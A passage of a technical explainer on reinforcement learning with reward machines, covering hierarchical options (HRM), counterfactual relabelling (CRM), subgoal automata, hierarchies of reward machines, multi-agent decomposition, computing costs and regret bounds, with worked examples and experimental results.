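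Someone still has to decide which options are worth learning. A reasonable choice is one option for each transition of the reward machine, since each transition marks a step of the task.

### One option per transition

HRM creates an option $\langle u, u_t\rangle$ for every pair of machine states joined by a transition. The option's goal is to move the machine from $u$ to $u_t$. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent must bring both coffee and mail to the office. The machine has the same shape as the free-order bridge machine. From $u_0$ (neither item), getting coffee leads to $u_1$ and getting mail leads to $u_2$. Getting the missing item then leads to $u_3$ (both items), and reaching the office from there ends the task with a reward of 1.

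This gives nine options. Five move the machine to a different state, and four correspond to self-loops, where it stays in the same state.

The agent may start $\langle u,u_t\rangle$ on any square if the machine is in $u$. The option ends as soon as the machine leaves $u$ or the environment reaches a terminal state, so $\beta$ is 1 in those two cases and 0 otherwise.

An option ends whenever the machine state changes, even if the change was unintended. If the agent sets out for coffee and crosses the mail square on the way, the machine moves to $u_2$ and the coffee option ends. The agent then chooses a new option in $u_2$.

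A self-loop option has no goal, so it runs until the agent happens to trigger a transition. In the coffee-and-mail task, it earns no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues left self-loops out of their experiments because no optimal policy in those tasks would choose them. They also dropped options for reaching bad outcomes, such as breaking a decoration. Which options can be dropped depends on the task. A self-loop option would be essential for the cart-pole machine described earlier, which gave a reward for every step the cart stayed in a region.

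### The reward for training an option

Each option has its own reward function, which adds a bonus $r^+$ for the intended transition and a penalty $r^-$ (a negative number) for any other transition out of $u$. With $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$, an option for a real transition, $u_t \neq u$, receives

$$r_{u,u_t}(s,a,s') = \delta_r(u)(s,a,s') + \begin{cases} r^+ & \text{if } u' = u_t \\ r^- & \text{if } u' \notin \{u, u_t\} \\ 0 & \text{if } u' = u \end{cases}$$

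The first term is the machine's own reward, so a robot that loses reward for using too much force still loses it while learning an option. Self-loop options receive only this term.

The last case follows Toro Icarte and colleagues' description of the penalty. Their formula, read literally, also applies the penalty on every step where the machine stays in $u$, which could defeat its purpose. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus is 1 and the penalty is −1. The intended transition is ten steps away and a wrong one is one step away. If only wrong transitions are penalized, the ten-step path has a value of about 0.39 and the wrong transition has a value of −1. If every intermediate step is also penalized, the ten-step path has a value of about −5.74, so the option learns to take the wrong transition immediately.

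### Training every option from the same step

The program trains all the options after every real step, including those the agent isn't following and those that start in other machine states. It uses the same relabelling as CRM, so it also needs an off-policy algorithm. Suppose the agent steps onto a coffee square, with the bonus and penalty above. The five remaining options learn the following:

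| Option | Purpose | Effect of the step | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\langle u_0,u_1\rangle$ | get coffee first | intended transition, option ends | 1 |
| $\langle u_0,u_2\rangle$ | get mail first | wrong transition, option ends | −1 |
| $\langle u_1,u_3\rangle$ | get mail when holding coffee | none, option continues | 0 |
| $\langle u_2,u_3\rangle$ | get coffee when holding mail | intended transition, option ends | 1 |
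| $\langle u_3,\text{terminal}\rangle$ | go to the office | none, option continues | 0 |

The agent has not delivered anything, but it has already learned something about reaching coffee in two of its options. In the earlier corridor example, the agent using CRM had learned something about walking to the office but nothing about finding coffee, because it had not yet made a delivery. With HRM, the agent can start improving its search for coffee after its first visit to a coffee station.

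The complete tabular algorithm keeps a table $\tilde q_{u,u_t}(s,a)$ for each option and a high-level table $\tilde q(s,u,u_t)$ for choosing among them:

1. Give every entry in the tables a starting value, and begin the episode with the machine in $u_0$.
2. If no option is running, record the current square as $s_0$. Choose an option $u_t$ from those that start in $u$, using the high-level table and the $\epsilon$-greedy rule. Set the step count $k$ and the accumulated reward $R$ to 0.
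3. Choose an action $a$ from the running option's table, take it, and observe $s'$ and its label $\sigma$.
4. For every option $\langle \bar u,\bar u_t\rangle$, compute $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)$ and update
$$\tilde q_{\bar u,\bar u_t}(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q_{\bar u,\bar u_t}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r_{\bar u,\bar u_t}(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{\bar u,\bar u_t}(s',a') - \tilde q_{\bar u,\bar u_t}(s,a)\,\bigr]$$
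Leave out the term with $\gamma$ if $\bar u' \neq \bar u$ or $s'$ is terminal.
5. Compute the machine's actual reward $r$ and next state $u'$. Add $\gamma^k r$ to $R$, then add 1 to $k$.
6. If $u' \neq u$ or $s'$ is terminal, the option has ended. Update
$$\tilde q(s_0,u,u_t) \leftarrow \tilde q(s_0,u,u_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,R + \gamma^k \max_{u_t'} \tilde q(s',u',u_t') - \tilde q(s_0,u,u_t)\,\bigr]$$
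Leave out the term with $\gamma^k$ if the task is over.
7. Continue from $s'$ and $u'$, returning to step 2 until the episode ends.

The published pseudocode appears to differ from these rules in two places. In the option update, it compares the next machine state with the agent's actual state $u$ instead of $\bar u$, which the stopping rule requires. An implementation that copied this would drop the future value for most options that start in other machine states, so their bonuses wouldn't spread back along the route. In the high-level update, it uses the agent's latest square instead of $s_0$.

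The high-level policy learns only from the machine's real reward, without bonuses or penalties, and it takes the agent's position into account. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with coffee 3 steps to the right, the office 5 steps to the right and the mail 4 steps to the left. Coffee is closer, but the whole errand takes 19 steps if the agent gets coffee first and 13 if it gets the mail first. The returns are about 0.15 and 0.28, so the high-level policy learns to plan ahead and get the mail first.

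### Why HRM can settle on a worse policy

However, each option learns to complete its own transition as quickly as possible. Its training reward does not depend on where the agent will be when the next stage begins.

Suppose the agent has to deliver only coffee and can choose between two stations. The near one is 4 steps away and 12 steps from the office. The far one is 6 steps away and 4 steps from the office. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a bonus of 1, the values at the start are:

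| | Near station | Far station |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 4 | 6 |
| Steps from there to the office | 12 | 4 |
| Value to the "get coffee" option | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ | $0.9^5 = 0.590$ |
| Value of the whole task | $0.9^{15} = 0.206$ | $0.9^9 = 0.387$ |

The option learns to go to the near station, so the agent gets about half the return it could have. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same problem in their office grid, where an agent trained with HRM goes to the nearest coffee station and takes a longer route overall.

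The high-level policy can't correct this because "get coffee" is the only option left in $u_0$ after the designer prunes the others, and the high-level policy can't control which station that option leads to. Further training doesn't help because the option's policy is already optimal for its own reward. A larger bonus doesn't help either, since it multiplies both values by the same factor.

CRM avoids the problem because its update for reaching a coffee station in $u_0$ includes the value of standing there in $u_1$. At the near station, with 12 steps left to the office, that value is $0.9^{11} = 0.314$, so the step onto the station has a target of $0.9 \times 0.314 = 0.282$. For the far station, the target is $0.9 \times 0.9^3 = 0.656$, which is high enough to make up for the two extra steps needed to get there from the start. HRM ends the option when the agent reaches either coffee station,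 and gives both steps a target of 1.

HRM reaches the best policy its options allow, called hierarchical optimality, only after those options have stopped changing. How far this policy falls short of the true optimum depends on the environment. If each event can happen in only one place, the agent always starts the next stage from the same square, so getting there as fast as possible does no harm. The loss can be large when an event can happen in several places, some of them better starting points for the next stage than others.

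A designer can fix the coffee example by treating the two stations as separate events that lead to separate machine states. HRM then learns an option for each station, and the high-level policy can choose the far one. But this makes the machine larger and goes against the earlier advice to distinguish between objects only where the task requires it. It is also impractical if coffee can be found in dozens of places.

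### Sharing policies between transitions

HRM learns separate options for getting coffee before the mail and getting coffee after it, although the two call for almost the same behaviour. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) use subgoal automata, which resemble simple reward machines with one state for success and another for failure. Each transition is labelled with a logical formula over the events, and transitions with the same formula share one policy. If the coffee-and-mail machine uses the plain labels "coffee", "mail" and "office", it needs three policies instead of five.

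Sharing is possible because an option's reward depends only on its formula. In the basic version, an option earns 1 when the formula becomes true and 0 otherwise. A second version adds a small penalty for each step and a large one for ending the episode in failure. Neither version has HRM's penalty for triggering the wrong transition, so if mail lies on the shortest route to coffee, the policy for "coffee" crosses it, whereas HRM's "get coffee first" option learns to avoid it. A shared policy also can't account for rewards that differ between machine states, such as a larger penalty for force when the robot is carrying something fragile.

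Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also compared this approach with QRM, CRM's predecessor, which they describe as learning one option per machine state instead of one per transition. In the coffee-and-mail task, QRM's policy for $u_0$ may head for the coffee from some squares and the mail from others, depending on which makes the whole task quicker. Tabular QRM therefore converges to an optimal policy, while the method with one option per transition generally does not.

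In randomly generated office grids, the options converged sooner than plain QRM on all three tasks: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting four marked squares in order. The researchers averaged the results over 50 grids and 20 runs. Their explanation is again that each option can learn from its own event before the agent has completed the task.

The grids contained two coffee stations, so short-sighted options could have taken needlessly long routes. The learning curves couldn't show this because they plot undiscounted reward, which counts a delivery after 200 steps as much as one after 20. The experiment is good evidence that options learn to complete the task earlier in training, but it doesn't show how short their final routes were.

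### Keeping policies when the machine changes

Separate policies are also useful when the agent has to learn the machine. ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata), the method in the same paper, works much like Krug and Neider's LSRM. It starts with an automaton that has no transitions. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, a logic-based learning program searches for a new one.

Whenever ISA learns a new automaton, it resets QRM's value functions, which become unreliable because each value depends on the stages that follow. With options, ISA resets only the high-level policies, since the policy for reaching coffee, for example, remains correct wherever "coffee" appears in the new automaton. If a new formula has no policy yet, ISA copies the one for the most similar formula. In one coffee run, ISA learned a new automaton after about 300 episodes. The agent with options recovered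 quickly, while the QRM agent needed several more episodes.

Finding the automaton becomes the main obstacle as tasks grow. In a 39 by 39 version of the Minecraft-like gridworld, ISA spent an average of 1.7 seconds finding the automaton for "make a bridge". For "get a gem", which needs an eight-state automaton, the average was more than 6,000 seconds, and 9 of the 20 runs exceeded the two-hour limit on a single search.

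### Machines that call other machines

Large tasks often contain smaller tasks that are useful elsewhere. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one machine call another, as a program calls a function. In one example, an agent makes a book by making paper and leather in either order and then visiting one more location. Paper and leather each have a small machine with two events. The book machine calls both, and the machine for a larger task can call the book machine.

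The complete state of a hierarchy of reward machines consists of the running machine, its current state, and a stack of unfinished calls. When a machine reaches its success state, the program removes the top call from the stack and returns to the machine that made it. If any machine reaches a failure state, the whole task fails. A machine may not call itself, directly or through others, so the stack has a maximum depth.

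Every such hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, called a flat machine, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two events in order, and each higher machine calls the one below it twice. With ten levels, the hierarchy has 20 transitions. The flat machine needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ transitions, one for each event in the full sequence.

The agent learns two kinds of option. A formula option takes ordinary actions until a certain formula over the events becomes true. A call option completes a whole machine by choosing other options. To act, the agent starts at the top of the hierarchy and keeps choosing options until it reaches a formula option, which selects the action. For the book, it might choose "make paper" and then "collect the first ingredient". All the formula options learn from every step, using a shared replay buffer.

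The program checks after each step whether the options still match the state of the hierarchy. If the agent is heading for the first ingredient for paper and comes across the first ingredient for leather, the hierarchy enters the leather machine. The program then replaces the paper option with the leather option, which can learn from what happened as if the agent had chosen it from the start.

However, once the agent has collected the first ingredient for paper, collecting the leather ingredient doesn't count in the hierarchy until the paper is finished. The book machine accepts the two sub-tasks in either order but doesn't allow the agent to interleave them. If the two ingredients are close together but far from where the agent processes them, the agent has to make an extra trip. As with the fixed-order bridge, no learning algorithm can avoid this.

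Learning at several levels at once is unstable because a call option chooses among lower options that are still changing. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore train call options only on cases where the lower option achieved its goal. This can make a call option overvalue risky options, since it would value an option that sometimes ends in lava as if it always worked. Keeping only the highest-reward copies can bias relabelling in timed reward machines in a similar way.

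The experiments used a 13 by 13 grid with four rooms and a lava square in each room. They compared options in the full hierarchy, options in the equivalent flat machine, and CRM in the flat machine, averaging over five runs with ten random grids each. On a task with two levels, the methods learned at similar rates. On tasks with three and four levels, options in the hierarchy learned fastest and CRM learned slowest. The hierarchy helped less on grids without lava, on small grids and in the water world, where the agent finds the events easily by moving around. Because every method got a correct, hand-written machine, these results measure only the effect of the structure on learning. The plots show undiscounted return, so they too give little information about route length.

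Hierarchies also make machines easier to learn from experience. Given a machine for filling a bucket, the program found the milk-bucket machine in 1.5 seconds. It needed 3.2 seconds to find the flat version, and the method Toro Icarte and colleagues used in the cookie rooms needed 347.5 seconds. For larger tasks such as the book and a cake, the program learned a hierarchy in a few minutes at most, while no method found a useful flat machine within the two-hour limit.

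Reusing policies accounts for most of the reduction in exploration. The program needs examples of the agent completing a task before it can learn a machine. On the milk-bucket task in the rooms with lava, an agent using single actions took 128 times as many episodes to collect these examples as one using options it had already learned. But the program must be given the number of levels each task needs in advance, and a large library of machines slows the search. Learning in the gridworld was five to seven times faster when the researchers supplied only the machines each task required.

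At every level of the hierarchy, each option optimises only its own sub-task, so the overall policy may be suboptimal. A "make paper" option can finish somewhere inconvenient for making leather, just as "get coffee" can finish at the wrong station. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave finding globally optimal policies over a hierarchy to future work.

### When options are optimal, and how they transfer

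*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which separately learned options do produce an optimal policy. Each sub-goal must be a single environment state, every step must carry a finite penalty, and the episode must end only when the agent completes the task. The agent must also be able to observe everything relevant, including outside events such as a delivery being cancelled.

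The first condition removes the coffee problem. If an option always ends in the same place, its policy determines only how efficiently the agent gets there, so the most efficient route is also best for the whole task. Singh's 1992 result on reusing solved sub-tasks depended on a similar condition.

The framework first learns one option per sub-goal, without reference to the task's automaton. It records each option's expected cost and where the option ends. A planner then works out the best sequence. For an option $o$ that takes $k$ steps to its sub-goal $g_o$ and moves the automaton from $u$ to $u'$, the calculation amounts to

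$$q(s,u,o) = R_o(s) + \gamma^k \max_{o'} q(g_o,u',o')$$

where $R_o(s)$ is the total reward along the way. Suppose the designer treats the near and far coffee stations as two sub-goals, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. The near station gives $-4 - 12 = -16$ and the far one gives $-6 - 4 = -10$, so the planner chooses the far one. Araki and colleagues tested this kind of choice with tasks such as "deliver package a or b, then c". A greedy method that always went to the cheapest next sub-goal ended up with lower returns.

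Because the options don't depend on the automaton, the planner can reuse them for a new task with the same sub-goals. It needed 10 to 50 rounds of replanning and no new experience in the environment. A version that learned the sequence with Q-learning instead of planning took about 50 to 250 rounds. QRM can't reuse its policies this way, because its policy for each machine state depends on everything that follows in that machine.

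Learning options one at a time also avoids HRM's need for an off-policy algorithm. Araki and colleagues used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, to train their options for two simulated robot arms, but they did without the extra data that relabelling would have provided.

On the robot arms, QRM took about ten times as many steps to train, but it eventually earned higher returns. Araki and colleagues attribute the slow training to QRM's single reward at the end of the task. They attribute the higher returns to the sub-goals being small spheres instead of single states, which breaks the first condition. An arm can pass through a sphere at different points and speeds, and some of these make the next movement easier. QRM can learn to swing through one target towards the next, while an option only learns to reach its own target efficiently. Most sub-goals in robotics are also regions, so the optimality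 guarantee will rarely hold exactly there.

An option's policy could take more of the task into account if it also depended on what comes next. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) applies this idea to instructions in temporal logic, with options that aren't tied to any one task. In the coffee example, "get coffee, with the office next" could learn to use the far station, and "get coffee, with the mail next" could learn to use whichever station is closer to the mail. However, the agent then has more behaviours to learn. With ten sub-goals, looking one sub-goal ahead turns ten behaviours into as many as 90 pairs, and looking further ahead multiplies them again.

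*Skill Machines* (2022) extends transfer by combining learned skills with logical operators, including "not", as well as in sequence. An agent could in principle combine a skill for reaching coffee with one for reaching decorations to get "coffee and not decoration". The paper reports that its agent can carry out new tasks described by any regular language without further training, provided that it already has the skills the task requires. Regular languages cover the same kinds of history that a reward machine can track.

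### Dividing a task among several agents

A reward machine can also divide a task among agents instead of into stages. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts with a machine for the whole team and derives a smaller one for each member.

In one example, three colored regions block the paths of three agents. The first agent presses a yellow button, which lets the second agent reach a green button. Pressing the green button lets the third agent join the second at a red button. These two agents must press the red button together before the first agent can cross to the goal. The first agent needs to know about the yellow button, the red button and the goal, but not about the green button or where the other agents are.

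To build the first agent's machine, the program takes the team's machine and merges any two states joined by an event that agent doesn't observe. If two merged states have transitions for the same event, the program also merges the states those transitions lead to. The resulting machine has three steps: press yellow, wait for red, and go to the goal. Each agent can then learn with QRM from its own position and machine.

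This greatly reduces the size of the problem. Ten agents on a grid of 100 squares have $100^{10}$ possible joint positions, far too many for a table. With separate machines, each agent needs table entries for only 100 squares per machine state. Each agent can also train alone, so it doesn't have to adapt to teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

The division is safe only if the small machines, running side by side, are equivalent to the team's machine. Suppose agent 1 must press A, and then agent 2 must press B. If agent 1 observes only A and agent 2 observes only B, neither machine tracks the order. Pressing B before A would then complete both machines, even though the team had failed. Letting agent 2 observe A as well solves the problem but requires some communication. Neary and colleagues give conditions for equivalence that a program can check before training.

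*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes this test by using knowledge about which sequences of events are possible. If a locked door prevents agent 2 from reaching B until agent 1 has pressed A, the wrong order cannot occur. The small machines then have to match the team's machine only on sequences that can happen, so agent 2 no longer needs to observe A.

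Neary and colleagues tested their method in three discrete environments. When two agents had to meet, their method found a successful team policy more than ten times faster than a single learner controlling both, and did about as well as an existing hierarchical method in which the agents learned independently. With ten agents, it still learned quickly, while neither that hierarchical method nor independent Q-learning succeeded within the allowed training steps.

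Their conditions guarantee that the team completes its task if every agent completes its part, but not that it does so in the fewest steps. If there were two yellow buttons, the first agent would have an incentive to press whichever one got it to the goal soonest, even if the other would have opened a shorter path for the second agent, because the first agent's machine contains nothing about the second agent's route.

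## How much interaction the methods save, and at what computing cost

After each real step in the environment, CRM and HRM make many updates, while the cross-product baseline makes one. This extra computation should let the agent learn from fewer steps. The Toronto group ran the first experiments to measure the saving and plotted performance against environment steps, so the plots don't show computing time.

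### One task or many

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM on agents that learned several tasks at once. They compared it with Q-learning on the cross-product and with a hierarchical method that had one option per event. A stronger version of the hierarchical method used the reward machine to drop options that couldn't lead to reward, such as going anywhere but A at the start of a patrol.

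In the office environment, each method ran 30 times for 50,000 steps. QRM soon learned optimal policies for all four tasks, the hierarchical methods converged on worse ones, and Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the step limit. QRM also did best on ten random maps of the Minecraft-like gridworld, with three runs per map, and on ten maps of the water world. The water world result was harder to predict, because training a neural network on experience from a different task can make it unstable.

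Testing only on several tasks gave some readers the impression that QRM was of no use for a single one. Toro Icarte and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a larger set of experiments on CRM and HRM:

| Environment | Base algorithm | Tasks | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | tabular Q-learning | 4 | 60 |
| Minecraft-like gridworld | tabular Q-learning | 10 | 60 (10 maps, 6 runs each) |
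| Water world | double DQN | 10 | 20 (10 maps, 2 runs each) |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | DDPG | 2, learned separately | 20 per task |

In the office, the agent had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol squares A to D, and deliver both coffee and mail, all without breaking a decoration. It switched to the next task after each episode. HRM learned fastest at first but levelled off below the optimum. CRM overtook it and soon performed all four tasks optimally. Both did much better than the baseline.

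The researchers then repeated the experiment with only the hardest task, coffee and mail. The methods ranked in the same order, but the gap between CRM and the baseline was smaller, partly because CRM had fewer machine states to learn from. The four office machines have 12 non-terminal states in total, so each step gives CRM 12 experiences when it learns all four tasks, but only four when it learns coffee and mail alone. The baseline improves its policy for only one task per episode, even when it is learning all four.

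The gap was much larger in the Minecraft-like world. Its longest task, "get a gem", requires five events and gives a reward only at the end, so an agent that explores at random rarely receives one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless" there. HRM again found good policies quickly but often ended with suboptimal ones.

In the water world, CRM did best when the agent learned all ten tasks, and HRM again started faster but finished lower. In the single-task test, the agent had to touch a red, a green and a blue ball in that order, and touching a ball of any other color ended the attempt. CRM ended with better policies on this task too. Nobody knows the optimal score in the water world, so the researchers scaled the results to the best run by any method. The results therefore rank the methods but don't show how close any came to optimal.

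In the gridworld experiments, HRM's options received a bonus of 1 for the intended transition and a penalty of 0 for a wrong one. Because the penalty was 0, the ambiguity in the published formula, described in the previous section, makes no difference to reproducing these results.

### How the choice of score changes HRM's loss

HRM's final policies were worse than CRM's in most of these experiments, but the size of the gap depends on how the policies are scored. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of 1 at the end. An optimal policy completes it in 100 steps, and HRM's policy takes 104. The table shows HRM's score as a fraction of the optimal score. The rows for $\gamma = 0.99$ and for total reward extend their example.

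| Score | HRM relative to optimal |
|---|---|
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.41 |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.66 |
| Discounted return, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.96 |
| Average reward per step | 0.96 |
| Total reward per episode, without discounting | 1.00 |

The group measured performance by discounted return in 2018 and by average reward per step in 2022, so the same small detour would look far worse in the earlier graphs. They changed the measure because discounted return depends heavily on $\gamma$. Average reward per step is also easier to interpret, since a score of 0.5 means the agent takes twice as long as necessary.

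Discounted return depends on how many extra steps the agent takes, while average reward per step depends on how large that number is relative to the length of the optimal route. If the optimal route took 10 steps and HRM's took 14, the discounted score with $\gamma = 0.9$ would still be 0.66, but the average reward per step would fall from 0.96 to 0.71. In the coffee example of the previous section, HRM takes 16 steps instead of 10 and would score 0.53 with discounting and 0.63 per step, a serious loss on either measure.

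### Two tasks for a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated six-jointed robot that runs forwards and backwards along a line. At each step, the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave it two tasks, both with a small penalty for using force. One suits CRM, and the other suits HRM, as they designed it to.

In the lap task, the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. By the end of training, agents with CRM completed 9 laps on average and agents with HRM completed about 6. Plain DDPG on the cross-product had not found a policy better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

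The baseline fails because the robot must reach B and then return to A before it gets its first reward. Suppose an untrained robot reaches B in one episode out of 20 and then gets back to A one time in 20. It would complete a lap about once in 400 episodes. With CRM, a robot that reaches A by chance while its target is B also produces an experience for the machine state in which A is the target, and that experience contains the reward of 1,000. If this happens once in 20 episodes, rewarded experience is 20 times as common as under the baseline.

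HRM also gets early rewards in this task, one for each point reached, but its options learn to arrive at full speed, so the robot runs on for a few steps before it can stop and turn. CRM's policy slows down before the turning point because its value estimates include the run back. Short-sighted options can therefore do harm even when each event happens in only one place, because the robot's speed on arrival is part of the state from which it starts the next stage.

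In the second task, the robot has to pass B, C, D, E and F in order and earns 1,000 on reaching F. HRM completed the task in fewer than 90 steps. CRM completed it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

CRM helps little here because the points lie along a line. The robot can't reach F without passing the others, so when it arrives, the machine is already in its last state and the real experience contains the reward. The copies for earlier machine states contain no reward, so CRM never provides one sooner than plain DDPG would. Many of the copies also describe impossible situations, such as a robot between D and E that has not yet reached B.

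HRM has two advantages in the same task. Its options earn a bonus at each of the five points, so the agent starts learning as soon as it reaches B. Running through B at full speed is also the best way to get to C, so the options lose almost nothing by ignoring the next stage.

The comparison suggests that CRM should help with the search for reward in a new task if an agent that is failing at its current stage is likely to trigger events that earn a reward in another. If the events can only happen in the required order, HRM is the better choice, provided that reaching one sub-goal quickly is a good start for the next. Two tasks on one robot are a small sample, but the reasons for the results follow from how the methods work, not from anything specific to HalfCheetah.

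### What the extra updates cost

Toro Icarte and colleagues also reported how long each method took to run. They used one processor core for the gridworlds and one graphics card (GPU) for the other environments.

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
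| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah, chain of points | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

In the gridworlds, running time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of updates. CRM makes one update per machine state, and HRM makes one per option, with an option for each useful transition. The four office machines have 12 states and 13 useful transitions, and CRM took about 11 times as long as the baseline and HRM about 13 times. The ten Minecraft machines have 42 states and 52 useful transitions, counting from the task descriptions, and CRM took about 38 times as long and HRM about 48 times. A designer can therefore estimate how long a tabular run will take by counting states and transitions.

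With neural networks, run time grows more slowly than the number of experiences because a GPU processes many experiences in parallel. The ten water world machines have 77 states in total, so CRM creates 77 experiences for each real step, but the run took only 7.5 times as long as the baseline. With a single task of three states, the run took about 10% longer than the baseline.

On HalfCheetah, CRM ran about as fast as the DDPG baseline or faster, and HRM was faster than the baseline on both tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues don't explain the shorter times. The lap machine has only two states, so CRM's batches contain 200 experiences instead of 100, and a GPU can probably process either number in about the same time. That could explain why CRM takes no longer than DDPG, but not why HRM is faster.

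### What remains at equal computing time

A method that needs fewer steps can still take longer to learn. If a method needs $N$ steps, each environment step takes time $e$, and the computation for each step takes time $c$, the total is

$$\text{time} = N(e + c)$$

Suppose the baseline needs 1,000,000 steps with 1 millisecond of computation each, and CRM needs 200,000 steps with 10 milliseconds each. In a simulator where each step takes almost no time, the baseline finishes in about 17 minutes and CRM in about 33. On a real robot that takes 100 milliseconds per step, the baseline needs about 28 hours and CRM about 6. With these numbers, CRM is faster whenever an environment step takes more than 1.25 milliseconds.

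The gridworlds are the worst case for CRM by this measure, since simulating a one-square move takes almost no time. In the time CRM needed for the four office tasks, the baseline could have taken 11 times as many steps, and in the Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, it could have taken 38 times as many. The published gridworld results compare the methods at equal numbers of steps. They are good evidence that CRM saves experience, but they don't show that it saves time, because the baseline is bound to catch up eventually and might have done so in the time CRM took.

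The result is much clearer in the lap task, where the long DDPG run used more than 11 times as much computing time as an average run with CRM and still found nothing. Extra speed doesn't help a baseline that almost never reaches a reward, so CRM keeps its full advantage here at equal computing time.

In the deep-learning comparisons, some of CRM's advantage may come from its larger training batches, described earlier, rather than from the relabelling. A baseline trained on equally large batches of real experience would separate the two effects, but Toro Icarte and colleagues didn't include one. This objection is weak for the lap task, because adding more experiences without rewards to a batch doesn't give the agent any rewards to learn from.

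Parallel hardware can reduce computing time further because the updates for different machine states can run at the same time. The authors expect a more powerful GPU to narrow the difference in running time.

### Tests at York University

Sun and Lespérance repeated the lap task ten times with DDPG plus CRM and with HRM, and got results that agreed with those from 2022. They added three HalfCheetah tasks with longer routes, turns or a choice of target, and three tasks for Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints that can walk in any direction. Each run lasted three million steps.

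CRM performed much better with soft actor-critic (SAC) than with DDPG. On the lap task, SAC with CRM needed 150,000 steps to match the best level that DDPG with CRM reached in the whole run, making it up to 20 times as fast. After two million steps its average reward was about 30% higher, and in its best episodes it completed about 11 laps, three more than DDPG with CRM. It also did better on the other six tasks, though its performance fluctuated more from one episode to the next.

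SAC was a better algorithm than DDPG, but it still needed CRM's relabelling. For Sun's master's thesis, finished in January 2023, Sun and Lespérance also ran both algorithms on the cross-product without CRM. Neither learned a good policy in three million steps, even though the lap task and a longer version of it were two of the easiest tasks in the set. Relabelling made the tasks learnable, and SAC then learned them faster than DDPG.

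HRM did reasonably well on HalfCheetah but earned almost nothing on Ant. Sun and Lespérance attribute the poor result on Ant to HRM's short-sighted options, since the gap between a locally good policy and the best one grows in a more complex environment. This can be only part of the explanation. A robot that overshoots its targets still completes laps, as HRM's HalfCheetah did, so an agent that earns almost no reward has probably not learned to reach the targets at all. HRM trained its options with DDPG, but DDPG with CRM earned substantial rewards on Ant, so DDPG alone doesn't explain the failure either. A plot of how often each option reached its own target would have helped to find the cause.

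The thesis also repeats the chain of points from B to F, with four runs per method. HRM learned fastest and collected the most reward, as in the Toronto result. DDPG with CRM came next. SAC with CRM often failed to reach F, although it had done best on the lap task with the same robot. Sun attributes the failures to SAC's reward for varied behaviour, which kept the robot trying movements in both directions when the task requires only one.

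One of the thesis experiments stopped every run after ten hours, which gives a direct measure of computing time. On the lap task, PPO without relabelling completed more than 5 million steps per hour, while PPO with CRM completed fewer than 0.5 million in all ten hours, so relabelling made it more than 100 times slower. On the longer version of the task, it was nearly 200 times slower. PPO didn't learn a good policy with or without CRM.

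Most of this slowdown comes from how the thesis adapts relabelling to PPO, rather than from relabelling for PPO in general. Its formula allows every combination of machine states along a trajectory, which gives $|U|^k$ versions of a trajectory with $k$ steps. With two machine states, 20 steps give more than a million versions. Sun notes that the number would have to be limited. Voloshin and colleagues' method would produce only two versions in this example, one for each starting state.

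### Regret bounds

Experiments can show a saving only for the tasks that someone has tried. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, derived mathematical guarantees for how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Their measure is the regret after $T$ steps:

$$\mathfrak{R}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $g^*$ is the average reward per step of an optimal policy, and $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives at step $t$. If the best patrol earns 0.05 per step and an agent earns 300 in its first 10,000 steps, its regret is $500 - 300 = 200$.

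The UCRL-PRM algorithm builds a model of the environment instead of learning values directly. It counts how often each action in each environment state led to each next state, and uses the counts to calculate a range of plausible transition probabilities. It then follows the policy that would get the most reward in the most favourable plausible environment. This makes the agent explore, because actions it has rarely tried have wide ranges and therefore look promising. The algorithm recomputes the policy when the number of observations has doubled for some environment state and action, or for some machine state and label.

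UCRL-PRM keeps one set of environment counts for all machine states, whereas a version that ignored the machine would keep separate counts for every pair of environment state and machine state. Like CRM, UCRL-PRM relies on the fact that the environment's response doesn't depend on the stage of the task.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the simpler version of the algorithm has the second of these bounds, and a comparable algorithm that ignores the machine has the first:

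$$D\,|U|\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T} \qquad \text{against} \qquad D\sqrt{\bigl(|U|^2 E + |S|^2 |A|\bigr)\,T}$$

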